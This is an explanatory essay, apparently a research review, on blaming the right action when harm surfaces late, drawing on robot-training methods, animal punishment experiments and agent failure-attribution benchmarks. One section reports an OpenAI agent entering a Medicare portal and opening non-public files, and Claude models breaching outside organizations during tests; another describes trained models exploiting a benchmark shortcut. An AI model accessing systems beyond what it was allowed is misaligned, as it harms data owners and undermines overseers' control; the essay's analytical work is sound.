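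The paper also describes a case like the robot that floods the floor every morning. In three simulated driving scenarios, the untrained agent was so unsafe that the evaluator would have had to label every long segment unsafe, so Chirra and colleagues used single-step segments instead. They did the same in tasks with small obstacles, which the agent touched only briefly, and used whole-episode labels in the remaining tasks. A script with access to the true costs supplied all the labels.

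*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) returns to the product and keeps it stable by summing logarithms and limiting how far each one can fall. Its network reads a trajectory step by step and estimates the probability that no violation has occurred so far. Each step's credit is the factor by which that probability changes. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.09 while the robot overfills the saucer, the overfilling gets a factor of 0.1. If it then stays at 0.09 while the robot folds towels, the folding gets a factor of 1, so it receives no additional blame even though it belongs to a bad run. Steps that are also common in accepted runs tend to get a factor close to 1.

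On 12 simulated tasks, agents trained this way learned to respect safety limits without knowing the costs or the limits. The evaluation also included noisy labels and a small study with human feedback. The researchers caution that the credits are useful for controlling an agent but don't necessarily show each step's true cost. An agent could therefore behave safely in these tasks even if some blame falls on the wrong steps.

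### Harm that appears after the label

The trajectory and segment methods all treat the label as a judgement of what happened within the labeled stretch. A stain that forms later violates that assumption and can make the comparison between runs misleading about the true cause.

Suppose the stain first shows 400 seconds after the overfilling, but the robot's morning session lasts only 300 seconds. On Monday the robot overfills the saucer and folds towels. The floor is still dry at the end, so the owner labels the session clean. On Tuesday the robot only dusts, but the owner finds Monday's stain and labels the session harmful. By the logic of the four mornings, overfilling the saucer and folding towels are both safe because Monday's session was labeled clean, so the dusting must be to blame. The robot learns to avoid a harmless chore and gains what appears to be good evidence that overfilling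 the saucer is safe.

The guarantee from Chirra and colleagues would not prevent this, because it depends on every unsafe state being labeled unsafe, and Monday's overfilling was labeled safe.

Checking more often doesn't solve the problem either. *TraCeS* allows labels at checkpoints during a run and assumes that a violation can't be undone. If step 20 is fine and step 40 is not, the first violation occurred between steps 21 and 40. In a longer session, the owner might find the floor dry at second 300 and stained at second 601. The same reasoning would place the violation between seconds 301 and 601. The stain did appear in that interval, but the interval excludes the overfilling at second 0 that caused it. More checkpoints would narrow the search to even fewer innocent chores.

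A learner that also counts later penalties, such as E-COACH, might still link the stain to the saucer. These studies don't test how well that works over a ten-minute delay full of unrelated chores. They also don't test a simpler remedy, in which the robot waits until someone finds a stain and then asks about specific entries in its log.

An owner could also wait a day before labeling, which would give most stains time to appear. But a day-long run includes more chores, so something else is more likely to go wrong, and she would have fewer trouble-free runs to show that the towels weren't to blame.

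## Experiments on delayed punishment in animals and people

Psychologists have long run experiments in which they let an animal act, wait a set time and then deliver something unpleasant, a procedure missing from the studies of side effects. Most of these experiments measure whether the animal stops the punished action. Few also measure whether it stops a harmless one, which would show misattribution.

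### Pigeons and accidental food

The best-known evidence that accidental timing can shape behavior comes from an experiment with food. Skinner fed eight pigeons at regular intervals, whatever they were doing, and six developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies from side to side. Skinner argued that a bird repeats the movement it happens to be making when food arrives, and is therefore likely to be making it again when the next food comes.

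Feeding the bird every fifteen seconds was very effective at forming a habit, and feeding it every minute was much less so, partly because the bird makes more unrewarded movements in a longer gap. Once formed, a habit could last a long time. After the feeding ended, one pigeon hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. When Skinner resumed the timed feeding, the hopping returned. After he let it die out again and resumed the feeding, the bird began walking around the cage instead.

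Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure and recorded when each behavior occurred. Their pigeons showed one set of behaviors after eating and another as the next food delivery approached, and there was little sign that the second set had started through chance pairings with food. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe the main rival to Skinner's explanation as "stimulus substitution", the idea that an animal responds to a signal for food much as it responds to food itself. Skinner stood by his original observation, writing in *Upon Further Reflection*, quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, that he is "quite sure" of it and has often repeated it as a lecture demonstration.

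This dispute matters less for a robot than for a pigeon, because Deep TAMER's designers wrote the rule that pairs feedback with recent actions, and nobody has to infer it from behavior. The difference between food and punishment matters more. A pigeon that repeats a movement because food happened to follow it keeps producing new coincidences, but also new evidence that the movement doesn't bring food. A robot that stops folding towels after disapproval produces no new coincidences and no evidence that folding was innocent, which is the hot stove effect again.

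### Shocks that come late

Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, reviews experiments in runways, lever boxes and shuttle boxes (cages with two compartments) in which later punishment suppressed an act less, a relation called the gradient of temporal delay of punishment. Camp, Raymond and Church (1967), in *Temporal Relationship Between Response and Punishment*, found this gradient in rats that pressed a lever for food and received a shock up to 30 seconds afterward. Cohen (1968), in a paper also titled *Punishment*, varied both the delay (0, 7, 14 or 28 seconds) and the strength of the shock to see how the two combine.

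Solinas, Lardeux and colleagues (2024), in *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, trained 48 male rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. About once a week, they added a shock 0, 3, 6 or 12 seconds after each rewarded press. The shock's duration started at zero, increased after every two trials, and returned to zero if the rat stopped pressing for five minutes, so each rat in effect chose how much shock it would accept.

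In sessions without shocks, the rats pressed about 122 times. They pressed about 22 times with immediate shocks, about 48 times with a six-second delay and about 51 times with a 12-second delay. The delayed shocks lost much of their effect but still cut pressing by more than half. The total electric charge the rats accepted rose about eightfold as the delay increased from zero to 12 seconds.

In *Some Effects of Delay of Punishment on Resistance to Temptation in Dogs*, Solomon, Turner and Lessac (1968) tested a punishment closer to household discipline. They swatted puppies with a rolled-up newspaper for eating horsemeat, but let them eat dry food. Some puppies were swatted at once, some after 5 seconds and some after 15. All of them learned to leave the meat alone while the experimenter was there, but the groups differed when the hungry dogs were left alone with it. The puppies punished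 at once held out for about two weeks, the 5-second group held out for about eight days, and the 15-second group gave in within minutes.

Anyone who tested these puppies only with the experimenter in the room would have concluded that the delay did no harm. An owner who watches her robot water the plant might make the same mistake if the robot's records show whether she is present.

None of these results shows a subject attributing late punishment to an innocent action. In the dog experiment, the late swat still came during or just after the meal, so the dogs had no unrelated activity to associate with it. The delays were also short, at most 30 seconds, compared with the 10 minutes between the overfilling of the saucer and the owner's discovery.

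### What else the animals stopped doing

A rat that presses a lever less may have learned that pressing brings shocks, or it may just be frightened. Solomon says that a single strong shock can make a rat freeze, and suggests that its fear then attaches to the sight and touch of the lever as well as to the movement of pressing. Researchers can't tell these two kinds of learning apart by counting lever presses alone.

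Punishment can suppress a specific act or make an animal reluctant to do anything. Experimenters can separate these effects by giving some animals shocks unrelated to their behavior. In an experiment from the 1960s, rats that received such shocks pressed a bar less than before, but rats that received a shock for each press cut back much more. Punishment therefore had both effects.

A 1974 study, whose abstract the Behaviorist Book Club has reposted, found a different result in pigeons. While a visual signal was on, one group got shocks for pecking a key and a matched group got shocks whether or not it pecked. The matched group pecked less during the signal than the group whose pecks brought the shocks. The researchers then made pecking turn on the signal, which discouraged pecking only in the matched group. The signal had become unpleasant to the birds whose actions did not explain the shocks.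 Of the shock studies here, this one comes closest to misattribution, though the signal was something the birds saw rather than something they did.

Solinas and colleagues used a flashing light to signal to rats when pressing would bring shocks. The more shock-sensitive half of the rats also pressed less the following day, when there were no shocks and the light was off, and they needed several safe sessions to recover. Delay does not seem to explain this apparently superstitious avoidance, because the rats avoided the true cause of the shocks, though in the wrong circumstances, and did so about equally at every delay, including zero.

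Late punishment may have had a broader effect on the rats' mood. At the end of the experiment, the sensitive rats spent less time in the exposed middle of an open box, a common sign of anxiety in rodents. An earlier study by the same laboratory, which used only immediate shocks, had found no link between sensitivity and anxiety, and Solinas and colleagues suggest that the delays explain the difference. They note that they measured anxiety only at the end, so they can't tell whether it came before or after the sensitivity to shock. A robot has no obvious counterpart to anxiety, but the nearest might be a penalty for one chore that also lowers the estimates for everything the network represents in a similar way.

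How long an animal avoids a punished act depends partly on what else it can do. According to Solomon, in most experiments where the effect of punishment wore off quickly, the hungry animals had no other way to get food, so they had to risk punishment or go without. Whiting and Mowrer taught rats one route to food, punished them for taking it, and then gave them a new rewarded route. The rats did not return to the old one. A household robot nearly always has another rewarded chore, so this result suggests that a robot wrongly penalized for folding towels could stop folding them for good. Such lasting avoidance would be useful if the robot had been penalized for the overfilling instead.

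### Illness and the wrong food

Solomon remarked in the same article that nausea is easy to produce, but that nobody had used it as a punishment. Two years later, Garcia and Koelling (1966) published *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*. Their rats drank flavored water from a tube that set off a light and a clicking noise at every lick. Some then became ill from X-rays or a drug, and others got an electric shock. Afterward, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavor but not the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

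Garcia's group also found that rats learned to avoid sweetened water even when a nauseating injection followed the drink by an hour or more, and other laboratories soon got the same result with gaps of several hours. These delays are far longer than any in the shock experiments and longer than the ten minutes in the saucer example.

The experimenters made the rats ill with an injection, but the rats learned to avoid the harmless sweetened water they had drunk earlier. Taste aversion in the laboratory is therefore a case of misattribution, produced by the same mechanism that protects wild rats from poisoned food.

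In *The Role of Interference in Association over a Delay*, Revusky (1971) gave rats a saccharin solution, followed 15 minutes later by either plain water or vinegar, and made them ill about an hour after that. The rats that had vinegar showed a weaker aversion to saccharin because the second flavor drew off some of the aversion. What happens during a delay can therefore matter to an animal, as well as how long the delay lasts. The household robot does chores during its ten-minute delay, and each chore could similarly draw some of the disapproval away from the action that prompted it.

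Children react in a similar way. In *Learned Taste Aversions in Children Receiving Chemotherapy*, Bernstein (1978) studied 41 cancer patients aged 2 to 16. Some ate an unusual maple-and-walnut ice cream shortly before receiving drugs that upset the stomach. Weeks later, she let the children choose between eating that ice cream and playing a game. Of those who had eaten it before the drugs, 21% chose the ice cream, compared with 67% and 73% in two comparison groups, one given the drugs without the ice cream and the other given the ice cream without drugs of that kind.

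The ice cream had not made these children sick. The older ones, at least, must have known that their medicine had, but they seem to have formed the aversion anyway. Telling a learner what happened may therefore not be enough to correct misattribution, because the explanation has to reach the part of the system that assigns the penalty. If an owner tells a robot that the stain came from the saucer, and the robot stores her sentence in a text log that the learning rule never uses, the penalty on the towels will remain.

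Broberg and Bernstein (1987) used this error to help patients in *Candy as a Scapegoat in the Prevention of Food Aversions in Children Receiving Chemotherapy*. They gave children a strongly flavored candy, coconut or root beer, between a meal and the treatment. At a later meal, these children were about twice as likely to eat some of the same food as children who had had no candy. The children developed part of the aversion to the candy instead of the food.

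A robot could try to create a scapegoat by blinking a lamp every few seconds, so that stray disapproval falls on the blinking instead of the towels. This would not work under Deep TAMER, because the towels would still get their own full label. A rule that divides a fixed amount of blame among actions could spare the towels. But Broberg and Bernstein wanted the chemotherapy to continue, so it did no harm for the candy to draw off the aversion. The robot's owner wants the overfilling to stop, and a lamp that absorbs her disapproval would leave it uncorrected.

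### Knowing what could have caused the harm

Garcia's rats linked illness to a flavor they had tasted an hour earlier because they did not treat every recent event as an equally likely cause. They associated feeling ill with flavors much more than with lights. A robot could also link a delayed harm to the action that caused it if it had some knowledge of which actions can cause which harms.

Suppose that, for the log of 601 one-second actions, the robot considers a second of pouring water 1,000 times as likely to stain a floor as a second of anything else it did. If it divides the blame in proportion, the overfilling gets 1,000/1,600, or 62.5%, compared with 0.17% under an even spread. With a slowly fading trace that has a decay factor of 0.999, the overfilling still gets about 55%. With a credit window of four seconds, the knowledge doesn't help, because the overfilling starts with a weight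 of zero and multiplying that by 1,000 leaves it at zero.

The robot also has to know what kind of harm to look for, and here the analogy with the rats begins to fail. Garcia and Koelling's rats could use the difference between nausea and a shock to the feet to narrow down the cause, but a press of the "bad" button is the same for a stained floor, a shrunken sweater and a broken cup. Without further information, the robot has no reason to suspect what it did to the floor more than what it did to the sweater. Separate buttons for damage to floors, clothes and dishes would help, as would a spoken word or a camera that follows the owner's gaze to the stain.

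Bernstein's ice cream shows that a plausible cause can still be innocent, since food can cause nausea but the ice cream had not. The same problem can arise with the robot. Suppose it also wiped a counter with a wet cloth for ten seconds, and it knows only that water stains floors. Each second of wiping then has the same weight as the second of overfilling, so the wiping gets about 86% of the blame and the overfilling about 9%. This protects the towels, but the wiping, which is also innocent, now carries a far heavier penalty than the towels would have received from an even spread. Prior knowledge helps most when few innocent actions resemble the true cause.

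It is also unclear where a robot would get this knowledge. Rats already have theirs when the experiment begins, but a designer would have to supply the robot's, and no designer foresees every side effect. Still, general knowledge can cover accidents the designer didn't foresee. A designer who never imagined an overflowing saucer could still have told the robot that wet floors usually have something to do with water.

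### Marking an act when it happens

In *Learning When Reward Is Delayed*, Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas (1979) reported another way to help animals learn despite a delay. Their rats chose between two sides of a maze and got food for the correct choice only after a minute or more. Left alone, the rats learned little. If the experimenter picked them up right after the choice, they learned which side brought food. A burst of noise or light at that moment also worked. The handling and the noise followed wrong choices as well as right ones, so the rats could not use them to tell which side was correct. Lieberman and colleagues proposed that these events *mark* the choice in memory, making the animal more likely to recall it when the food arrives.

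These rats were waiting for food, so the result does not directly show that marking helps with punishment. A related technique does work for shocks. In one experiment, 24 rats learned to press either of two bars for food that came 30 seconds later, and then received shocks for using the bar they preferred. Immediate shocks drove them to the other bar. Shocks 24 seconds late had significantly less effect, but they worked about as well as immediate ones when a signal came between the press and the shock.

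A robot that logs its actions doesn't need a mark to remember what it did at second 0, but it could use marks to narrow down which actions a late disapproval might be about. Suppose it flags any action that might have lasting effects, such as pouring, cutting or heating, and this flags five of the 601 entries in its log. If a late disapproval is divided equally among those five, the overfilling gets 20% of it and the towels get none.

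The weak point is deciding what to flag. Lieberman's experimenters knew which choice mattered, and they marked every one. If the robot flags only what is unusual, it will miss the overfilled saucer, because it overfills the saucer every morning. If it flags everything that could conceivably do damage, the shortlist will grow to nearly the full log. There is also little point in asking the owner to do the marking, because an owner who is present to mark the overfilling could disapprove of it right then.

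### A perfect log and a missing link

Rats and pigeons probably do worse with long delays partly because they forget and partly because other events interfere. The robot's entry for second 0 is as exact at second 601 as when the robot wrote it. A robot's preference for recent actions is therefore a choice by its designer, who assumed people respond quickly. In this respect, the animal experiments probably make the robot's problem look harder than it is.

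In other respects, the experiments make tracing disapproval to its cause look easier than it is. The experimenters knew the cause because they had connected the shocker to the lever. In the studies of contingent shock, the punishment followed the act on a fixed schedule, dozens or hundreds of times. The animal also had only a few things to do in its cage while it waited. The owner of the stained floor misses some leaks and notices others after delays that vary from day to day, and in the meantime the robot works through half a dozen chores. The robot's log records all of this exactly but doesn't identify which action caused the stain.

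People can use words or a record to link a late penalty to the action it punishes. In the cooperation experiment *When punishment strikes late*, players could punish one another, but each punishment took effect five periods after it was inflicted. Delayed punishment still increased cooperation substantially, but it was efficient only when the penalties players received were clearly linked to their past contributions. Programs meant to reduce unwanted behavior often can't deliver a penalty promptly either. *Increasing the suppressive effect of delayed punishers*, a review of laboratory and applied research, collects ways to make late penalties work better.

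The most direct way to restore the link for the robot would be to let its owner open the log and point to the pouring at second 0. She would need to know or work out which entry she is looking for.

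## How often it happens: late discoveries and tests of finding the responsible step

No published study appears to measure how often an agent trained by approval and disapproval wrongly attributes disapproval to an innocent action, so the error could be common or rare.

Two other kinds of evidence cover parts of the question. Records of real incidents show how long harm can go unnoticed, and so how far back a learning rule might have to go. Tests on the logs of working agents show how well people and language models can find the step that caused a failure.

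### Players who changed the wrong decision

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a related error in people. Each of the 26 players commanded five aircraft in a simulated naval battle. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, they decided how many aircraft to send on attack and how many to use for defense. One AI system advised them on attack and another on defense. Players saw their final score only when the game ended, which could be several minutes after a decision that affected it.

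The timing of the defense affected scores most, and players tended to do better if they launched their defending aircraft late and a few at a time. The timing of the attack made less difference, yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and left their defense unchanged. Parakh and Feigh conclude that these players blamed the wrong decision.

The evidence for this is how people played, but a player who holds back aircraft after a loss may simply have become more cautious. Players could also watch the battle unfold, so the final score was not their only clue. The study doesn't estimate what share of losses people blamed on the wrong decision, and its learners were people, not machines trained by approval.

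### Eight weeks between act and discovery

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says that on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found out in mid-August. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that cites the company's account, says staff were then reviewing earlier activity after a different incident in July. A Greek news report, Reporter.gr's *Νέο καμπανάκι για την ΤΝ*, also dates the discovery to August. OpenAI notified the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the act.

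If mid-August means August 15, the act went undiscovered for 58 days, or about 5 million seconds. Deep TAMER's four-second credit window would have to be more than a million times longer to reach back that far. With an eligibility trace that decays by a factor of 0.999 per second, the strength of the act after 58 days would be a decimal point followed by more than 2,000 zeros. (Nothing suggests that OpenAI uses either rule. The comparison only shows the difference in scale.)

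Almost all of the eight-week delay was noticing delay, since the agent opened the files on June 18 and the act could have been discovered soon afterward. OpenAI also found the act by going through records, which makes this case quite different from the saucer example. A person who finds a harmful act in a log already knows which entry it is. If she penalizes the agent, she can attach the penalty to that entry, so even a delay of eight weeks need not cause any misattribution.

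Disclosure dates are less informative than discovery dates. In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Up to four months passed between the earliest incident and the disclosure, but Anthropic may have known about the breaches for part of that time.

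These accounts concern late discovery, and they give no evidence that anyone penalized an agent for the wrong action. They are also a poor sample, because companies and journalists report serious incidents, and harms that nobody has found are missing. The cases do show that even a company with the staff and logs to look for problems can take weeks to notice one.

### Finding the faulty step in a log

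The owner of a household robot might also have a log to search. Researchers have tested how well such searches work for *language-model agents*, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by writing text and using tools such as a web browser. These agents can fail without any error message. The consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out.

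In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 systems. In each system, several agents worked together to answer a difficult question, often by searching the web. Each run is labeled with the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

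Three experts on AI agents worked out these answers by reading the logs and, where necessary, checking the websites the agents had visited. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers, disagreed about some of those when they compared notes, and discussed the disputed cases until everyone agreed. The benchmark's answers are therefore careful shared judgements, but the experts didn't test them by correcting each mistake and running the system again to see whether it would succeed.

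Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o, and compared three ways of searching. The model could read the whole log at once, go through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for naming the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%.

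All three methods did much worse on long logs, and almost never found the exact step in runs of 93 to 130 steps. The household robot's log has 601 entries for one ten-minute stretch.

The models did better on totals than on individual cases. In the runs from one carefully designed system, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. That may be enough for a developer deciding which part of a system to repair, but a learning rule that adjusts the agent after every complaint has to act before the totals are available.

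In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labeled every error in 148 logs, not only the decisive one, and found 841. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, located errors with 54.6% accuracy on web-research logs and 23.8% on software-repair logs. When it also had to name the type of error, its accuracy fell to 18.3% and 5.0%. Accuracy was again lower on longer logs, and some logs were too long for several models to read.

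The human labels in TRAIL seem more stable than the first answers in Who&When. Reviewers checked 63 of the logs and changed the labels on between 5% and 6% of the entries. That figure probably understates how hard the task is, since most entries contain no error and the reviewers were checking existing labels. Labeling and verifying one log took nearly two hours.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured agreement more directly. Three people labeled each of 486 failed runs, and at least two of them agreed on a usable label in 98.2% of customer-service-style runs from one benchmark and 91.9% of much longer programming runs. Agreement between two out of three people is a modest standard, but the results suggest that people who study a log closely can often identify the same mistake.

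The decisive errors in these programming and service runs often came in the middle of the log or later. In Who&When they tend to come early, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026). Always blaming recent steps would therefore be more accurate for some kinds of work than for others.

### Better scores in 2026, and a shortcut

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, raised the accuracy on Who&When considerably. Their method uses a language model to draw a graph of the log, with a link wherever one step used the result of another. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their contents came from and how later steps used them, and prompts the model to identify the error that decided the outcome.

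In one example, a system of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, a web agent retrieved a table with all the necessary entries. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer* when it compared the rankings, and at step 19 the system first gave the wrong answer, five instead of six. The graph leads back from step 19 through step 16 to the table. Because the table was correct, the method attributes the error to step 16.

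| Test | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best methods of Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| 300 logs from Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Newer language models account for some of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues repeated the three older searches with current models, the highest rate of finding the exact step was 37.5%. The search method also matters a great deal, since the same model scored 17.9% when it read the whole log at once and 52.7% when it used the graph.

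The responsible step is easier to establish for the figures in the table's last row. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the makers of Who&When Pro produced its 12,326 failed runs. They inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so the step that caused the failure is known. However, an inserted error can look different from a natural one.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) covers 311 runs of a text-game agent that normally wrote down its reasoning at each step. Because of how the error was inserted, the reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was correct in 310 of the 311 runs.

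Xu and Gao then trained language models on the benchmark's answers. These models scored between 99.7% and 100%, about 41 percentage points above GPT-4.1, which had no such training. But when the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about 4. In every answer that changed from right to wrong, the model chose a step after the real error, usually toward the end of the run.

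This closely parallels the robot and the towels. The trained models had learned a rule of thumb about where faults lie, and when it stopped working, they attributed failures to later, innocent steps. Their near-perfect scores did not reveal the problem. Deng and colleagues did not train their models on the benchmark's answers, so this shortcut probably explains little of their result. Still, the 52.7% on naturally occurring failures seems a safer guide to performance in real use than the 80.3% on inserted errors.

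### From a failed task to a stained floor

None of these percentages measures how often misattribution happens. An agent fails a task when it doesn't do what someone asked, but the robot with the saucer did everything its owner asked and also stained the floor. Each benchmark log covers one task, and the model searching it is told that the task failed, while the robot's log covers several unrelated chores, all of them successful.

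The two kinds of mistake also leave different evidence. In the film example, the error passed from one step to the next until it reached the answer, so a chain of entries led back to it. No later entry in the robot's log uses the result of the overfilling, so the graph would have no chain leading back to it.

The stain might be easier to trace in one respect. If the owner says "there's water on the floor by the plant" instead of pressing a button, a language model could supply the knowledge of likely causes that a designer would otherwise have to give the robot. These benchmarks don't test that kind of search for a cause.

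A wrong diagnosis becomes misattribution only if it changes what the agent learns, for example because a program automatically penalizes whichever step the diagnosis identifies. If a developer checks the diagnosis against the log and discards it, she loses a few minutes and the agent is unaffected.

Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for future ones. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the same system without the diagnoses, which suggests that even imperfect diagnoses can help. But an instruction based on a wrong diagnosis could tell an agent to avoid something harmless, and a higher average score would not reveal the mistake.

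If a developer penalized every step that the method named on Who&When, almost half of the penalties would miss the decisive step. Many would miss it narrowly, since 71.7% of the answers were within three steps of it. Three steps is a small error in a discussion about film rankings, but for a household robot it could mean a penalty for putting away the watering can instead of for filling the saucer.

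### One score for the whole episode

Developers often train language-model agents with reinforcement learning on a single score per episode, such as whether the final program passes its tests. In a simple, common setup, the agent attempts the same task several times. The learning rule subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and applies the difference to every step of that attempt. The difference is a numerical trajectory label, so recent steps get no more blame than early ones.

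Suppose the household robot practices the same morning eight times. It overfills the saucer in one attempt, which scores 0, and the other seven attempts score 1. The average is 0.875, so every step in the bad attempt gets 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and every step in the others gets 1 − 0.875 = +0.125.

If the robot folded towels in all eight attempts, the folding receives seven small rewards and one large penalty:

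7 × 0.125 − 0.875 = 0

The overfilling occurred only in the bad attempt and keeps its full −0.875. The comparison within the group has cleared the towels, although the bad attempt on its own blamed everything equally. (This simple sum treats each attempt as having the same influence on the policy, which real training rules only approximate.)

Towel folding gets a lower total when practice is less balanced. If the robot folded towels in the bad attempt and in only three of the good ones, the total is 3 × 0.125 − 0.875 = −0.5. More attempts would reduce this error if the two chores vary independently. If the robot overfills the saucer in all eight attempts, every score equals the average, so the robot learns nothing about towels or saucers.

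All of this assumes the score counts the stain, which a pure task score does not. A score that a program calculates at the end of the episode also can't include harm discovered eight weeks later. To include that harm, the developer would have to keep the log, go back to it and change the score.

Equal credit may also resemble how people learn from late results. In the two experiments reported in *Credit Assignment*, people performed most like a computer model that gave every decision in a sequence the same credit. Models that passed credit backward one step at a time did worse than people at first but eventually did better.

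A developer can score each step separately instead of blaming the whole episode. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes one such method and tests it on the 184 logs in Who&When, treating the step with the lowest score as the decisive error. This test can show whether low scores coincide with the steps that experts blamed, but not how an agent trained on those scores would behave, including whether it would stop avoiding innocent actions. Step scores could concentrate the penalty on the overfilling, but inaccurate scores could concentrate it on an innocent step involving a towel.

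### Changing one action and running it again

A more direct way to find a cause is to change one action and see whether the result changes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for such a test in its title and proposes to make it part of a reporting standard. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, gives the basic calculation:

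effect of an action = score of the original run − score of the run without that action

Suppose a run scores 0 if it ends with a stain and 1 if it doesn't. The original run scores 0. Without the overfilling, the floor stays dry, so the effect of the overfilling is 0 − 1 = −1. Without the towel folding, the stain appears anyway, so the effect of the folding is 0 − 0 = 0. The delay no longer matters, as long as each run lasts long enough for the stain to appear.

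One rerun isn't always enough, because a language model can make different choices from the same starting point. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore restores all the information the agent had at a given step, changes that step and reruns the agent from there many times. It reports the range of outcomes with a margin of error. It can also rerun the step without changing anything, to measure how much the result varies by chance.

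Changing one step at a time can still give the wrong answer when two actions were each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the robot overfilled the saucer and also left a dripping watering can beside it. Correcting only one mistake leaves the floor wet, so both appear innocent. *Causal Agent Replay* handles this with *Shapley values*, which average an action's effect over every order in which the actions could be added. Whichever mistake is added first makes the floor wet, and the other has no further effect. Each is added first in half of the orders, so each gets half the blame.

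The time such tests take grows quickly with the number of actions tested. Testing all 601 actions in the robot's log, with ten reruns of ten minutes each, would take almost 42 days of continuous work. If the robot's owner or a language model narrowed the list to five suspects, the same tests would take a little over eight hours. Log review and reruns therefore work best together, because the review only has to include the true cause among the suspects.

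*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a test that doesn't require a full rerun. It leaves the log unchanged up to one decision, edits what the model could see at that point and compares the choices the model makes next. Later events can't affect the comparison. For the saucer, this test would show whether a reminder about the water level makes the robot pour less. It would not show whether the pouring caused the stain, because the test ends before any water reaches the floor.

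Another compromise is to replay what other people did. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies in a conversation, then sends the same user messages as before. This isolates the effect of the change, but a real user might have responded differently to the new reply.

The survey lists obstacles that matter even more for side effects, including hidden conditions, actions that nobody can undo and outside services that change between runs. A developer can restore a program's files from a saved copy, but she can't restore a stained floor. She could still have the robot water the plant again the next morning with a towel under the saucer. Testing in a simulated house would be quicker, but only if its builder had included what happens to water after it leaves the saucer. When an agent has broken into a government's website and opened files, rerunning its actions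 there to identify the cause would mean breaking in again.
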